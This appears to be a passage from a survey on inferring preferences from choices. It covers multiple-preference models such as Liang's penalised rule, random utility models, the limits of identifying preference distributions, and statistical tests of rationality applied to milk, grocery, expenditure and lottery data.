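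### Why short menus reveal little

If every menu has two options, the rule never returns more than two preferences. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every choice between two options, so ε₂ is always zero.

If a person picks A over B 80% of the time, they may prefer A and choose B by mistake the other 20%, or they may have two opposite preferences and act on the less common one 20% of the time without error. Both explanations produce the same data. The rule finds one preference if the penalty for adding another is more than a fifth of the observations, and two if it is less, so the answer depends entirely on the error rate the analyst assumed. The same ambiguity arises when people choose between two chatbot answers.

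A third option doesn't help much. Suppose someone chooses at random from A, B and C, where the full menu and the three pairs are equally common. On average, one ranking leaves 54% of these choices unexplained, two leave 8%, and three leave none. This is almost the same pattern as in the restaurant, where one ranking left 53% and two left 7%, yet this person has no preferences. Liang's theorem assumes that errors are rare, so it doesn't cover such a person, but an analyst couldn't tell that from the data.

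Longer menus make it easier to distinguish customers who choose at random from customers with two real preferences. If customers in the restaurant ordered at random from its ten dishes, one ranking would explain only about 22% of their choices and two would explain about 44%. Two rankings explain 93% of the choices of customers with two real preferences.

### Milk in Denmark

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for the fewest preferences that could explain 500 Danish households' purchases of six kinds of milk at the prices they paid. Liang applied the new rule to their approximate results. For each number of preferences, the table gives the number of households whose purchases remain unexplained and the error rates at which the rule would select that number, if the analyst sets the penalty for each added preference at 500 times the error rate.

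| Preferences | Households unexplained | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | below 1.6% |

(The figures of 26 and 8 follow from the values of λ at which, according to Liang, the answer changes.)

An analyst who assumes an error rate of 5% would add a preference only if it explained at least 25 more households. The third preference meets this threshold because it explains another 53, but the fourth explains only 18. Liang recommends assuming slightly more error than one expects, and argues that the last two of the five preferences are better understood as errors. Accepting all five would mean believing that at most 1.6% of the purchases were mistaken, which seems very low for real shopping data.

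The argument is reasonable, but the 5% does not come from the data. The word "error" is also a problem, because each household contributes only one observation, a month of purchases, and a single observation can't be inconsistent with itself. The 26 households whose purchases are not explained by three preferences may have made mistakes, or they may have tastes that few other households share. To find out, the analyst would need to see the same households buy milk again.

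### Predicting new choices

If the extra preferences are real, they should help predict what people choose next. Liang simulated two cases, each with four options. In both, the analyst could see the context of every choice and had to work out which preference went with which context. The analyst learned from 20 choices, then predicted 100 new ones, and Liang repeated this ten times.

In one simulation, the person had opposite preferences in two contexts and almost never made errors. The best single preference predicted 47% of the new choices, while Liang's rule predicted 95%, 93% or 78% when a preference had to explain at least 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The working paper's table attributes the 47% to the method of Kalai and colleagues, but this must be a mistake, because the text describes the Houtman-Maks rule, and a single ranking that is right in one context and wrong in the other should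 predict about half the choices.

In the other simulation, the person had the same preference in all five contexts but made errors fairly often. Giving each context its own best-fitting preference, in the spirit of Kalai and colleagues, predicted 64% of choices correctly. Each context had only about four choices, so a single error could easily change a ranking. Liang's rule predicted 77%, 83% and 84% of choices correctly at the same three penalty levels. Even someone who knew the true preference could have predicted only about 86%.

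The gains are large, but in each simulation one of the two extreme methods would have done as well as Liang's, though the analyst would not know which one to use. The highest penalty gave the worst predictions with two preferences and the best with one. An analyst with plenty of data could choose the penalty by testing predictions on choices held back from the estimation, but this requires knowing the contexts.

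### Knowing how many preferences, but not which

Choice data can show how many preferences a person has without showing what they are. Suppose a person ranks the options A, B, C in one mood and B, A, C in another, so that C is last in both. If we replace the second ranking with B, C, A, the person will never make a choice that contradicts the new pair. The change could affect only choices of A, and the first ranking already explains all of those because it puts A first.

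An analyst who looks only for the smallest set of preferences could therefore conclude that the person sometimes prefers C to A, even though they never choose C when A is available. Liang proves that this problem arises with every set of three or more preferences, because another set of the same size always explains the same choices, however much data there is. A pair of preferences can be the only pair that explains the choices, but only if the top option in each ranking is the bottom option in the other.

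Counting preferences even favours the wrong answer. A set of rankings that disagree more can explain more possible choices, so it never fits worse and may fit better if it happens to explain some errors. Liang's remedy is to charge for every distinct choice that the preferences allow instead of for every preference. On menus drawn from A, B and C, the person's real rankings allow six:

- A or B from the menu of A and B
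- A from the menu of A and C
- B from the menu of B and C
- A or B from the full menu

The false pair allows all of these choices and also allows choosing C from the menu of A and C. If the person never makes that choice, the analyst has no reason to allow it and selects the real pair.

With enough data, this method recovers exactly which choices the person's preferences allow. Several sets of preferences may still fit, but they all allow the same choices from every menu. But the method needs much cleaner data, because the rarest genuine choice has to be more common than all errors put together. If the two moods in the example are equally common and so are the four menus, errors must stay below about 11%. In the restaurant, which has 2,026 possible menus, they must stay below about 0.05%.

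Knowing the context in which a person made each choice is much more useful. The analyst can then look for a rule that assigns a preference to every context, again with a penalty for each different preference. Several contexts may share a preference. Liang shows that, under similar conditions on the error rate, this recovers the preferences themselves, because the analyst no longer has to guess which choices belong together. For example, someone may have one attitude to risk in all their insurance decisions and another in their pension decisions. Liang cites Einav and colleagues (2012), who studied decisions in six financial domains and found that a single attitude to risk could account for the choices of only just over 30% of people.

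### Sorting people into types

Crawford and Pendakur's method is one of several that divide people into types and require a single preference to explain all the choices within each type. *What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) links people in a graph if their choices directly contradict each other. The smallest number of types that avoids all such contradictions is the number of colours needed to colour the graph so that no two linked people share a colour. The paper then uses cluster analysis to decide who belongs to which type, and applies the method to Dutch data on labour supply.

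A single division into types can be arbitrary, because someone whose choices fit two groups has to go into one of them. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, repeats the division many times. In each round, the method draws a few choices at random from each person's record and assigns people to groups in random order. Each person joins the first group whose choices, combined with their own, still satisfy GARP, or starts a new group if there is none. The similarity of two people is the share of rounds in which they are in the same group.

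Seror applied this to the grocery purchases of 480 American households over 26 months. Two households compared directly were compatible 99% of the time on average, but in the repeated division they ended up in the same group only 37% of the time. The figures differ because comparing two households finds only the contradictions between those two, whereas a group also contains longer cycles that pass through several households. Family size was the household characteristic most reliably related to the differences.

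Two households with identical tastes can be placed in different groups because of which households were already there, so the 37% does not mean that nearly two thirds of pairs have different preferences. Seror warns that the similarity of any particular pair depends on the procedure for forming groups, and relies only on overall patterns that stayed the same under other procedures.

These methods sort people into groups but do not separate one person's changing preferences. Seror assumes that each person's preferences are stable and acknowledges that, if they change, the result will reflect an average over the person's different states. A shopper who wants different food in winter and summer could be placed with one group in some rounds and another group in others, and would then appear moderately similar to both.

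In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026) consider an analyst who sees only how often each option was chosen in total. The hidden types may be different people, or one person at different times. They show that the analyst can recover the types if and only if the types behave differently enough.

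## Random utility models, in which choices are draws from a distribution of preferences

Liang's rule counts how many preferences a person needs and lets the menu influence which one they act on. A random utility model allows any number of preferences but fixes how often each one applies. Before every choice, the person draws a preference from a distribution, then picks whatever that preference ranks highest on the menu. The distribution is the same for every menu, so the probability that the person picks option x from menu M is

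P(x, M) = total weight of the preferences that rank x above everything else in M.

The preferences are strict rankings, without ties. Suppose a person has three of them:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 35% |
| C, B, A | 25% |

From the full menu, this person picks A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. If C is unavailable, the third ranking leads to B, so they pick B 60% of the time and A still 40%. From B and C, they pick B 75% of the time. Their choices are often inconsistent, but each is the best one under the preference that applies at that moment.

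The idea comes from psychology. In 1927 Thurstone proposed that when people compare two things, each produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and people pick whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. Block and Marschak brought the idea into economics in 1959 and stated it as a distribution over rankings of all the options.

### One person, many people, or errors

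Lin notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) that the distribution can describe either one person's changing preferences or preferences across a population. The table above could describe one person on 100 days or 100 people on one day, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The distribution can also describe errors. Suppose someone always prefers A to B to C but picks the worse option in 10% of comparisons. A random utility model reproduces these choice probabilities exactly if it gives the ranking A, B, C a weight of 80% and spreads the other 20% evenly over all six possible rankings. In any comparison, half of that 20% falls on rankings that place the worse option higher, which gives the 10% error rate. Five of the six rankings in the distribution are therefore not preferences the person ever held.

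Records of the same people over time can separate changing tastes from differences between people. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each person draws a new utility function in every period, with any correlation allowed between that person's draws. If the draws are perfectly correlated, each person has a fixed preference and only differences between people remain. With less correlation, a person's preferences change over time. The model can be tested only with many people or many repetitions, because if one person chooses once per period and their preference may change freely in between, some sequence of preferences explains whatever they do.

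### Majorities that form a cycle

The first section described three people with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, whose majority choices form a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox of voting. In a random utility model, one person can have all three rankings, each with a weight of one third. That person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

If this person makes 300 choices from each pair in exactly these proportions, the Houtman-Maks rule discards 400 of the 900 choices, and the three rankings tie for the best fit. A random utility model uses all 900 choices, which are enough to recover the distribution. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the probabilities of the three majority choices can't add up to more than 2. Here they add up to exactly 2, so every ranking with positive weight must agree with two majorities. Only the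 three cyclic rankings do. B ranks above A in only one of them (B, C, A), so that ranking must have a weight of one third, and the same argument gives the weights of the other two.

This argument also limits how strong a cycle can be. If the person picked A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, the probabilities would add up to 2.1, but no distribution of rankings can produce a total above 2.

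### What a fixed distribution rules out

In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu can never make the person more likely to choose one that was already there, a property economists call *regularity*. Any preference that ranks A above B, C and D also ranks A above B and C, so the probability of choosing A can only fall or stay the same when D is added to a menu of A, B and C.

The diner who chooses chicken over steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs, violates regularity because adding frog's legs raises the probability of steak from 0 to 1. Kalai and colleagues could explain the diner with two rankings because they let the menu determine which ranking applies. A random utility model does not allow this, so it can't represent the customers in Liang's restaurant either. It can represent preferences that depend on the weather, which can vary independently of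 the menu, but not preferences that depend on a clue the menu provides.

With three options, regularity is all the model requires. With four or more, it isn't enough. Suppose someone picks A from these menus with the following probabilities:

| Menu | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| A, B | 50% |
| A, B, C | 40% |
| A, B, D | 40% |
| A, B, C, D | 20% |

Adding an option never raises the probability of choosing A. When the only options are A and B, that probability is 50%. Adding C lowers it by 10 percentage points, which is the combined probability of the preferences that rank C above A and A above B. Adding D instead also lowers it by 10 points. Adding both can lower it by at most 20 points, so A should still be chosen at least 30% of the time.

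Block and Marschak turned this reasoning into formulas that add and subtract choice probabilities. For any option and any set of rivals, the formulas give the weight of the preferences that rank exactly those rivals above the option. In the example, the weight of the preferences with C and D above A and A above B is 50 − 40 − 40 + 20 = −10%, which is impossible. Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none of these weights is negative, some distribution of preferences produces the choice probabilities.

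Falmagne's condition requires choice probabilities from every possible menu, which analysts rarely have. McFadden and Richter found a condition that works for any collection of menus. An analyst picks some statements of the form "the choice from this menu is one of these options", with repetition allowed, and adds up their probabilities. The total must not exceed the largest number of these statements that a single ranking could make true. The 70% cycle fails because its three probabilities add up to 2.1, while a single ranking can make at most two of the three statements true.

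Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves this result in one paragraph. Each ranking determines a choice from every menu, and a random utility model produces a weighted average of these patterns. The possible averages form a solid with flat faces. McFadden and Richter's inequalities hold exactly for the points inside it or on its surface. (Deciding whether a limited sample of choices satisfies them is a statistical question, which the next section takes up.)

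Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that anyone maximises a preference. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) start from a population in which half the diners rank chicken, steak, frog's legs and the other half rank steak, chicken, frog's legs. They then replace this population with one in which half the diners switch from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu, and the other half switch from steak to chicken. None of the new diners has a consistent preference, but the total choosing each dish from each menu is the same as before because the two kinds of switch cancel out.

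A small change in the shares breaks the cancellation in this example. If 51% choose chicken from the full menu and 49% choose steak when the menu is chicken and steak, at least 2% of diners must have consistently chosen chicken both times. Caliari and Petri show that a population can consist entirely of inconsistent people only if the preferences in the equivalent random utility model are sufficiently uncorrelated. But almost every random utility model is compatible with some inconsistent people, so an analyst needs individual records to tell whether individuals are consistent.

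### Tastes that the data cannot connect

Even if every choice does maximise a preference, the choice probabilities may not determine the distribution. Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998. It has four options and two possible distributions:

- half the weight on A, B, C, D and half on B, A, D, C;
- half the weight on A, B, D, C and half on B, A, C, D.

The two distributions have no rankings in common, but they produce the same choice probabilities from every menu. All four rankings put A and B above C and D. If a menu contains both A and B, each has a probability of one half. If it contains only one of them, the person always picks that one. If it contains only C and D, each has a probability of one half.

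The distributions differ in which tastes occur together. Whoever prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first distribution, but D to C in the second. Giving each of the four rankings a weight of one quarter also fits, and then a preference between A and B carries no information about the preference between C and D. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, trace the ambiguity to the general fact that the probabilities of two traits do not determine the probability that they occur together.

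This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to infer values. Suppose a learner sees someone pick A over B and must predict whether that person, in the same mood, would prefer C or D. The answer is certain to be C under the first distribution and D under the second. Or suppose a host must choose one of A and B and one of C and D for all 100 guests, and chooses A and C. Under the first distribution, 50 guests get their favourite from both pairs and the other 50 get it from neither. Under the second, every guest gets exactly one favourite. These outcomes differ greatly in fairness, but the host could not learn which to expect from any number of further single choices.

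*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows that whenever two preferences in a distribution have the same top group of options but rank the options differently both within that group and below it, another distribution produces the same choices. Exchanging the lower parts of the two rankings gives this other distribution. Caradonna and Turansick prove that such exchanges are the only source of ambiguity, since a sequence of them connects any two distributions with the same choice probabilities.

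With three options, only one distribution of preferences can produce a given set of choice probabilities, as Block and Marschak already knew, because three options can't be divided into two groups of at least two. With four or more options, any distribution that gives some weight to every ranking produces the same choice probabilities as other distributions. This includes the widely used logit model, even though its utilities may be unique once the analyst has assumed the logit formula. Turansick also shows that, with choice probabilities from every menu, finding out which preferences exist is as hard as finding their weights, so an analyst can't list the types of people first and count them later.

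The data can still limit how probable each ordering could be. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) use linear programming to find the highest and lowest probability each ordering could have, given the observed choices. In Fishburn's example, the share who prefer A to B is known exactly, but the share who prefer both A to B and C to D could be anything from zero to one half.

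Joint records, which show what each guest picked from A and B and also from C and D, make the two distributions easy to tell apart. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the same point for choices between lotteries, where joint choices from a small number of menus can be enough to identify the distribution if the preferences are suitably restricted. Using joint records is straightforward when preferences differ between people but each person's are stable. When one person's preference changes, both choices have to come from the same draw, so the analyst must assume that the person's mood lasted through both.

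### Assumptions that make the distribution unique

Analysts who have only choice probabilities can restrict the preferences they allow. A popular restriction, due to Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), is *single-crossing*. It requires an order of the options, for example from risky to safe, and a matching order of the preferences. As we move along the order of preferences, a safer option may come to rank above a riskier one, but never the reverse. People can then differ only in how cautious they are.

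Each pair of options now divides the list of preferences at a single point. The probability of choosing the safer option is the total weight of the preferences beyond that point. Different pairs divide the list at different points, so the analyst can find the weight of each preference by subtracting one total from another.

In Fishburn's example, suppose A is safer than B and C is safer than D. The first distribution satisfies single-crossing because its cautious ranking puts A above B and C above D, and its bolder ranking reverses both. The assumption excludes the second distribution, whose rankings are each cautious in one pair and bold in the other. If D were safer than C, the assumption would instead exclude the first distribution and keep the second. The choices are the same in both cases, so the analyst's ordering of the options determines which distribution is kept.

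Other assumptions resolve the example differently. Suleymanov (2024) requires that, given which options are in the top group, their order is independent of the order of the options below them. This selects equal weights on all four rankings. Any choice probabilities that fit a random utility model fit exactly one distribution of this kind, so such data can neither contradict nor support the assumption. Manzini and Mariotti (2018) allow only two preferences. This usually gives a unique answer, and Fishburn's example is an exception only because the weights are equal. If the person picked A over B and C over D 60% of the time each, the only two preferences that fit would be A, B, C, D with a weight of 60% and B, A, D, C with a weight of 40%.

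Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), calculate how much an analyst has to exclude. If a list of permitted preferences is to guarantee a unique distribution over n options, it can contain at most

(n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2

of the n! possible rankings. That is 18 of 24 rankings for four options, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 for nine, so with nine options the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of them. Single-crossing is stricter still and permits at most seven rankings of four options and 37 of nine. Chambers and Turansick also show that cyclic rankings like those in Condorcet's example always have unique weights, however many options there are. A distribution can therefore be easy to recover even when its majorities make no sense as a ranking.

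When the options are lotteries, a natural restriction is that every preference follows expected utility theory, in which the value of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the distribution of preferences is then unique. For example, if the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and the utilities of $0 and $100 are set to 0 and 1, a preference is a single number u, the utility of $50. Someone offered either $50 for certain or a chance t of $100 takes the gamble if t is greater than u, so how often they gamble at each value of t gives the whole distribution of u. With more prizes, the analyst can recover the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, which determines how the utilities vary together.

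But people violate expected utility theory in well-known ways, so Lin examined whether the result survives under more realistic theories. The answers depend on the theory:

| Theory | How it departs from expected utility | Is the distribution unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment aversion | one extra number changes how much outcomes above the lottery's own value count | yes |
| Weighted expected utility | each prize has a weight as well as a utility | with three prizes, but not with four or more |
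| Betweenness | requires only that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both | no |

Lin's counterexample for betweenness is a version of Fishburn's. Two preferences agree on which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize, but rank the lotteries above and below that level differently. Exchanging the lower parts gives two new preferences with the same choice probabilities. The joint choices still differ, because for two particular pairs of lotteries, the chance that the person picks the first lottery from both is zero under the original preferences and one half under the new ones.

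The number of parameters in a theory doesn't determine whether the distribution is unique. Weighted expected utility has only a few parameters, but its distribution isn't unique when there are four prizes. Lin points out that another theory, in which people judge an uncertain option by the worst of many possible beliefs, has infinitely many parameters and a unique distribution. Nobody yet has a general account of which theories have a unique distribution.

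### From a distribution to a ranking

Even when the distribution of preferences is unique, different rules for reducing it to a single ranking can disagree. The person at the start of this section has only three options, so with enough data the learner can find the weights of 40%, 35% and 25% exactly. The most common ranking is A, B, C. But the person picks B over A 60% of the time, C over A 60% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, so the majority ranking is B, C, A, with A last instead of first.

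The learner could instead assume that the person has an underlying preference and occasional cravings, as Honda (2021) does. In that model, every other ranking is the underlying one with a single option moved. Of this person's three rankings, only B, C, A can be the underlying one, since moving A to the top gives A, B, C and moving C to the top gives C, B, A. The learner would then treat 40% of the choices from the full menu as cravings for A. The learner could also average the rankings, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, so the learner would need another source for the strength of each preference.

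The appropriate rule depends on what the distribution represents. If it describes 100 people, choosing a ranking is a voting problem, and Condorcet's example shows that majority preferences may not form a ranking. If it describes one person's moods, a learner who can ask the person before each choice doesn't need an overall ranking. If it describes the person who errs in 10% of comparisons, the true ranking is the most probable one and matches the majority choice in every pair, so both rules recover it.

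## Testing whether choices could come from a fixed distribution of preferences

McFadden and Richter's condition can serve as a test. The analyst lists every pattern of choices that a single ranking could produce, and looks for a weighted average of these patterns that equals the observed choice probabilities. If there is none, no fixed distribution of preferences can explain the choices.

Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. At most 20% of their preferences rank B above A, and at most 20% rank C above B. So at least 60% rank A above B and B above C, and all of these put A above C. This reasoning gives the *triangle inequality*:

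P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.00 | passes |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | 1.05 | fails |

In the passing case, the weights are 60% on the ranking A, B, C and 20% each on B, C, A and C, A, B. In the failing case no weights work, even though the majority choices form a ranking. Choices can also pass when the majority choices form a cycle. The Condorcet cycle in the previous section passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, found real examples in two well-known experiments on choices between pairs. Four of the 26 subjects had majority choices that were not transitive, yet a random utility model could explain their choices.

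For larger problems, let π be the list of choice probabilities, and let A be a table with one column for each consistent pattern, containing a 1 for every option the pattern picks and a 0 for every other option. The data pass if there are weights ν, none of them negative, such that

Aν = π.

The analyst must know which menu each choice came from. Separate records of a shop's stock and total sales don't include this information. *Marginal stochastic choice* (Azrieli and Rehbeck, 2025) shows that a random utility model has no testable implications for such data.

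### Purchases and sampling error

A shopper can choose from infinitely many bundles, so the possible patterns of choice can't be listed bundle by bundle. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, make the list finite by dividing each budget into a few segments. The test depends only on which of the other budgets could also have paid for a purchase, and that is the same for every bundle in a segment.

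The buyers of apples and pears from the first section had 10 to spend, first when both fruits cost 2 and later when apples cost 3 and pears 1. The two budget lines cross at 2.5 apples and 2.5 pears. Ignoring anyone who buys exactly that bundle, there are four patterns:

| Apples at the first prices | Apples at the second prices | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 2.5 | fewer than 2.5 | yes |
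| fewer than 2.5 | more than 2.5 | no |
| more than 2.5 | fewer than 2.5 | yes |
| more than 2.5 | more than 2.5 | yes |

No consistent person buys few apples at the first prices and many at the second. So if everyone is consistent, the share who buy few at the first prices and the share who buy many at the second can't add up to more than 100%.

Now suppose an analyst surveys 200 people at each set of prices and finds shares of 52% and 50%. The total is 102%, but its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the excess may easily be due to chance. Kitamura and Stoye extend this reasoning to any number of budgets by measuring how far the estimated probabilities, π̂, are from the nearest probabilities that a random utility model can produce:

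J = N × the smallest value of Σ wᵢ(π̂ᵢ − (Aν)ᵢ)², for weights ν that are not negative.

Here N is the sample size and the wᵢ are fixed positive numbers. J is zero if the estimates fit the model exactly. Simulated samples from a population that satisfies the model and is close to the data show how large J could be by chance. The p-value is the share of simulated samples that are at least as far from the model as the real one. In the simulated population, every consistent pattern must have a small positive weight, which shrinks as the sample grows. Without this adjustment, the test could reject a true model too often.

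In simulations with three budgets, the test needed large samples to detect some violations reliably. For one population that violated the model, the test rejected the model in 33% of samples with 100 people per budget and in 98% with 1,000. For a population further from the model, it rejected the model in 93% of samples even with 100 people per budget.

### Two verdicts on British households

Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 records from households with a car and at least one child. They compared seven or eight consecutive years at a time and divided spending into three to five types of goods. The longest list had 336,467 consistent patterns. Their program builds each pattern one budget at a time and abandons it as soon as a cycle appears, so even the longest lists took at most an hour to compute.

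The estimated probabilities were inconsistent with the model in 67 of the 75 comparisons, but none of the violations was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.13. Kitamura and Stoye suggest that small estimation errors may explain why there were so many small violations. When prices change little between two years, the true shares in a comparison like the one for apples can add up to just under 100%, so small errors will often push the estimated total above 100%. In one case, the estimated total was 100.6%.

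The survey interviews different households each year, so these results concern a population. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, point out that the model allows individual preferences to change over time as long as their distribution in the population stays the same. They also note that McFadden and Richter's condition requires everyone who faces the same prices to spend the same amount. Real households spend different amounts, so Kitamura and Stoye had to estimate what people would buy with the median budget, and their result depends partly on that estimate.

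*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion with data from the same survey. It rejects random utility and finds support for a model in which people may have intransitive preferences, but no two of a person's purchases may directly contradict each other. The two models are similar. With three goods and three budgets that all cross, the second model allows the 27 of 64 possible choice patterns that contain no direct contradiction. Random utility allows 25 of those 27 and excludes the other two because they are three-step cycles.

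Most of Kitamura and Stoye's estimates were also outside the random utility model, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the gap between the estimates and the model is larger than chance would produce. Youmbi uses their statistical tools, which suggests that the results differ because of the sample or the demand estimates. Until someone explains the difference, the survey is poor evidence for or against transitive preferences.

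Households may also misreport what they buy. As the first section showed, a difference of less than a hundredth of a unit can decide whether purchases satisfy GARP, so a recording error could easily create a violation. Aguiar and Kashaev (2021) address this problem in data that follow the same households over time. They treat each household's true purchases as unknown and require them to be consistent. Almost any records could be made consistent by assuming the right errors, so they also assume that the errors average to zero across households. They reject the theory only if no distribution of errors meets both conditions. This avoids treating mistakes in the records as inconsistent choices, but the assumption about the average may be wrong for goods such as alcohol, which people may tend to under-report.

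### A population can pass when its members would fail

Suppose half the shoppers buy one apple and four pears at the first prices, then three apples and one pear at the second, so each of them is inconsistent. The other half buy four apples and one pear, then one apple and seven pears, which is consistent. At the first prices, 50% of all shoppers buy fewer than 2.5 apples, and at the second prices, 50% buy more than 2.5. These shares add up to exactly 100%, so the population passes.

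The same purchases could have come from two groups of consistent shoppers. One group buys one apple each time, with four pears at first and seven later. The other buys four apples at first and three later, with one pear each time. An analyst who sees only the totals can't distinguish this population from the one in which half the shoppers contradict themselves.

Im and Rehbeck (2021), in *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling*, show that a population can pass the test even when half of its members are inconsistent. In the apple example, a population cannot pass if more than half of its members are inconsistent, because every inconsistent shopper counts towards both shares. The limit can be higher with other menus. Caliari and Petri's diners passed even though all of them were inconsistent.

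A failed test provides some information about individuals. If the two shares were 60% and 55%, at least 15% of the shoppers would have to be inconsistent. But if the shares add up to 100% or less, the inconsistent share could be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two.

### Testing one person at a time

In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) tested individuals. Each of 141 people chose six times from every menu of two or more options from a set of five lotteries. There are 26 such menus, so each person made 156 of these choices. The lotteries, with prizes updated for inflation, came from a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky had tried to produce cycles. A better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize. The researchers mixed in 40 choices between other lotteries to make earlier answers harder to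 remember, and paid out one of the chosen lotteries at the end.

McCausland and colleagues had choices from every menu, so they could test Falmagne's full set of conditions. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that a person's choice probabilities satisfy random utility, and the other put no restrictions on them. Under the unrestricted model, the probability that random utility held was about 6% before any choices were seen. The data could raise this to 100% at most, so the Bayes factor in favour of random utility could not exceed about 17, however many choices a person made, while the evidence against it had no such limit.

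| Bayes factor for random utility | People |
|---|---|
| above 2.7 | 22 |
| 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
| 0.37 to 1 | 17 |
| 0.05 to 0.37 | 5 |
| below 0.02 | 4 |

Four participants clearly violated random utility. For most of the others, the evidence favoured random utility but was too weak to support a conclusion about any one of them. The combined evidence was much stronger, and suggested that between 80% and 96% of participants satisfied random utility. These conclusions changed little when the researchers varied their initial assumptions about the choice probabilities. But the data hardly distinguished random utility from the weaker condition of regularity.

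The test assumes that a person's choice probabilities stay the same throughout the session. One participant clearly broke this assumption by starting with one lottery in each of the ten pairs and then switching to the other for good, perhaps because they had worked out a better strategy. McCausland and colleagues point out that if someone follows one random utility model and later another, their total choices look much like those from a single model that mixes the two. A learner that used only the totals would keep giving weight to preferences the person had abandoned, although the order of the choices would reveal the change.

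The high pass rate also depends on the menus. The best-known violation of regularity is the *asymmetric dominance effect*, in which people become more likely to choose an option when the menu also includes a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. The effect is "highly robust", according to a literature survey that McCausland and colleagues cite. It could not appear in their experiment because none of their five lotteries was clearly worse than another.

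Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, study whether having more options can make people worse off. They argue that existing tests probably miss many cases. One reason could be that a longer menu leads some people to give up and take the default option but leads others to leave the default for something better, so the total choosing the default may not change. In a new experiment, they find strong evidence of overload using tests based on the full random utility conditions, which compare choices from many menus.

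Results may also vary with what people are choosing. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) provides data for testing random utility in populations across 32 kinds of choice, including fine art, travel itineraries and pizza toppings.

### Setting aside what a stochastic model cannot explain

A test gives only a pass or a fail, but a model that fails may still explain most of the data. The Houtman-Maks rule measures how much of the data one preference can explain. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, introduce a similar measure that also works for stochastic models. They divide the observed choice probabilities, ρ, into a part that follows the model and an unstructured remainder:

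ρ = λδ + (1 − λ)ε.

Here δ is a version of the model with particular parameters, ε can be any choice probabilities, and λ is the share of the data that the model explains. The aim is to make λ as large as possible, which is called *maximal separation*.

The remainder can't contain a negative number of choices. So for every option on every menu, λδ can't be larger than ρ, which means that λ can't be larger than ρ/δ. The smallest of these ratios determines how much one version of the model can explain, and the analyst picks the version for which it is largest:

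λ* = max over δ of [ min over all options a and menus M of ρ(a, M) / δ(a, M) ].

If someone picks A over B 70% of the time, a model with one preference predicts 100%, so λ* is 0.7. If they also pick C over D only 60% of the time, λ* for both pairs together falls to 0.6, because it is determined by the pair the model predicts worst.

Apesteguia and Ballester applied this to 87 people's choices between every pair of lotteries in a set of nine. Each lottery had one, two or three equally likely prizes. The table shows the share each model explains and one of the choices that prevents it from explaining more.

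| Model | Share explained | Limiting choice | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One preference | 0.51 | £30, £12 or £10 over £40, £12 or £5 | 51% | 100% |
| Constant error | 0.68 | £30, £12 or £10 over £40, £12 or £5 | 51% | 74% |
| Logit | 0.74 | £40 or £5 over £20, £15 or £12 | 39% | 53% |
| Ordered random utility | 0.78 | £20 or £15 over £17 for certain | 42% | 53% |

(The shares come from unrounded figures.) The constant-error model gives the same ranking as the model with one preference, with £17 for certain at the top and an even chance of £50 or nothing at the bottom. It adds an error in about 26% of comparisons. A higher error rate would bring the prediction in the table closer to the data, but it would also predict that too many people choose the gamble paying £20, £15 or £12 over the one paying £20 or £15, when only 17% did.

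The ordered random utility model is a single-crossing model of attitudes to risk. It gives a weight of 44% to the most cautious preference and about 24% to preferences that favour risk. Under all four models, most people in the group avoid risk, but the models differ in how they account for the minority choices. A single preference leaves 49% of the data unexplained. Ordered random utility attributes most of that 49% to considered choices by people with other attitudes to risk, leaving 22% unexplained.

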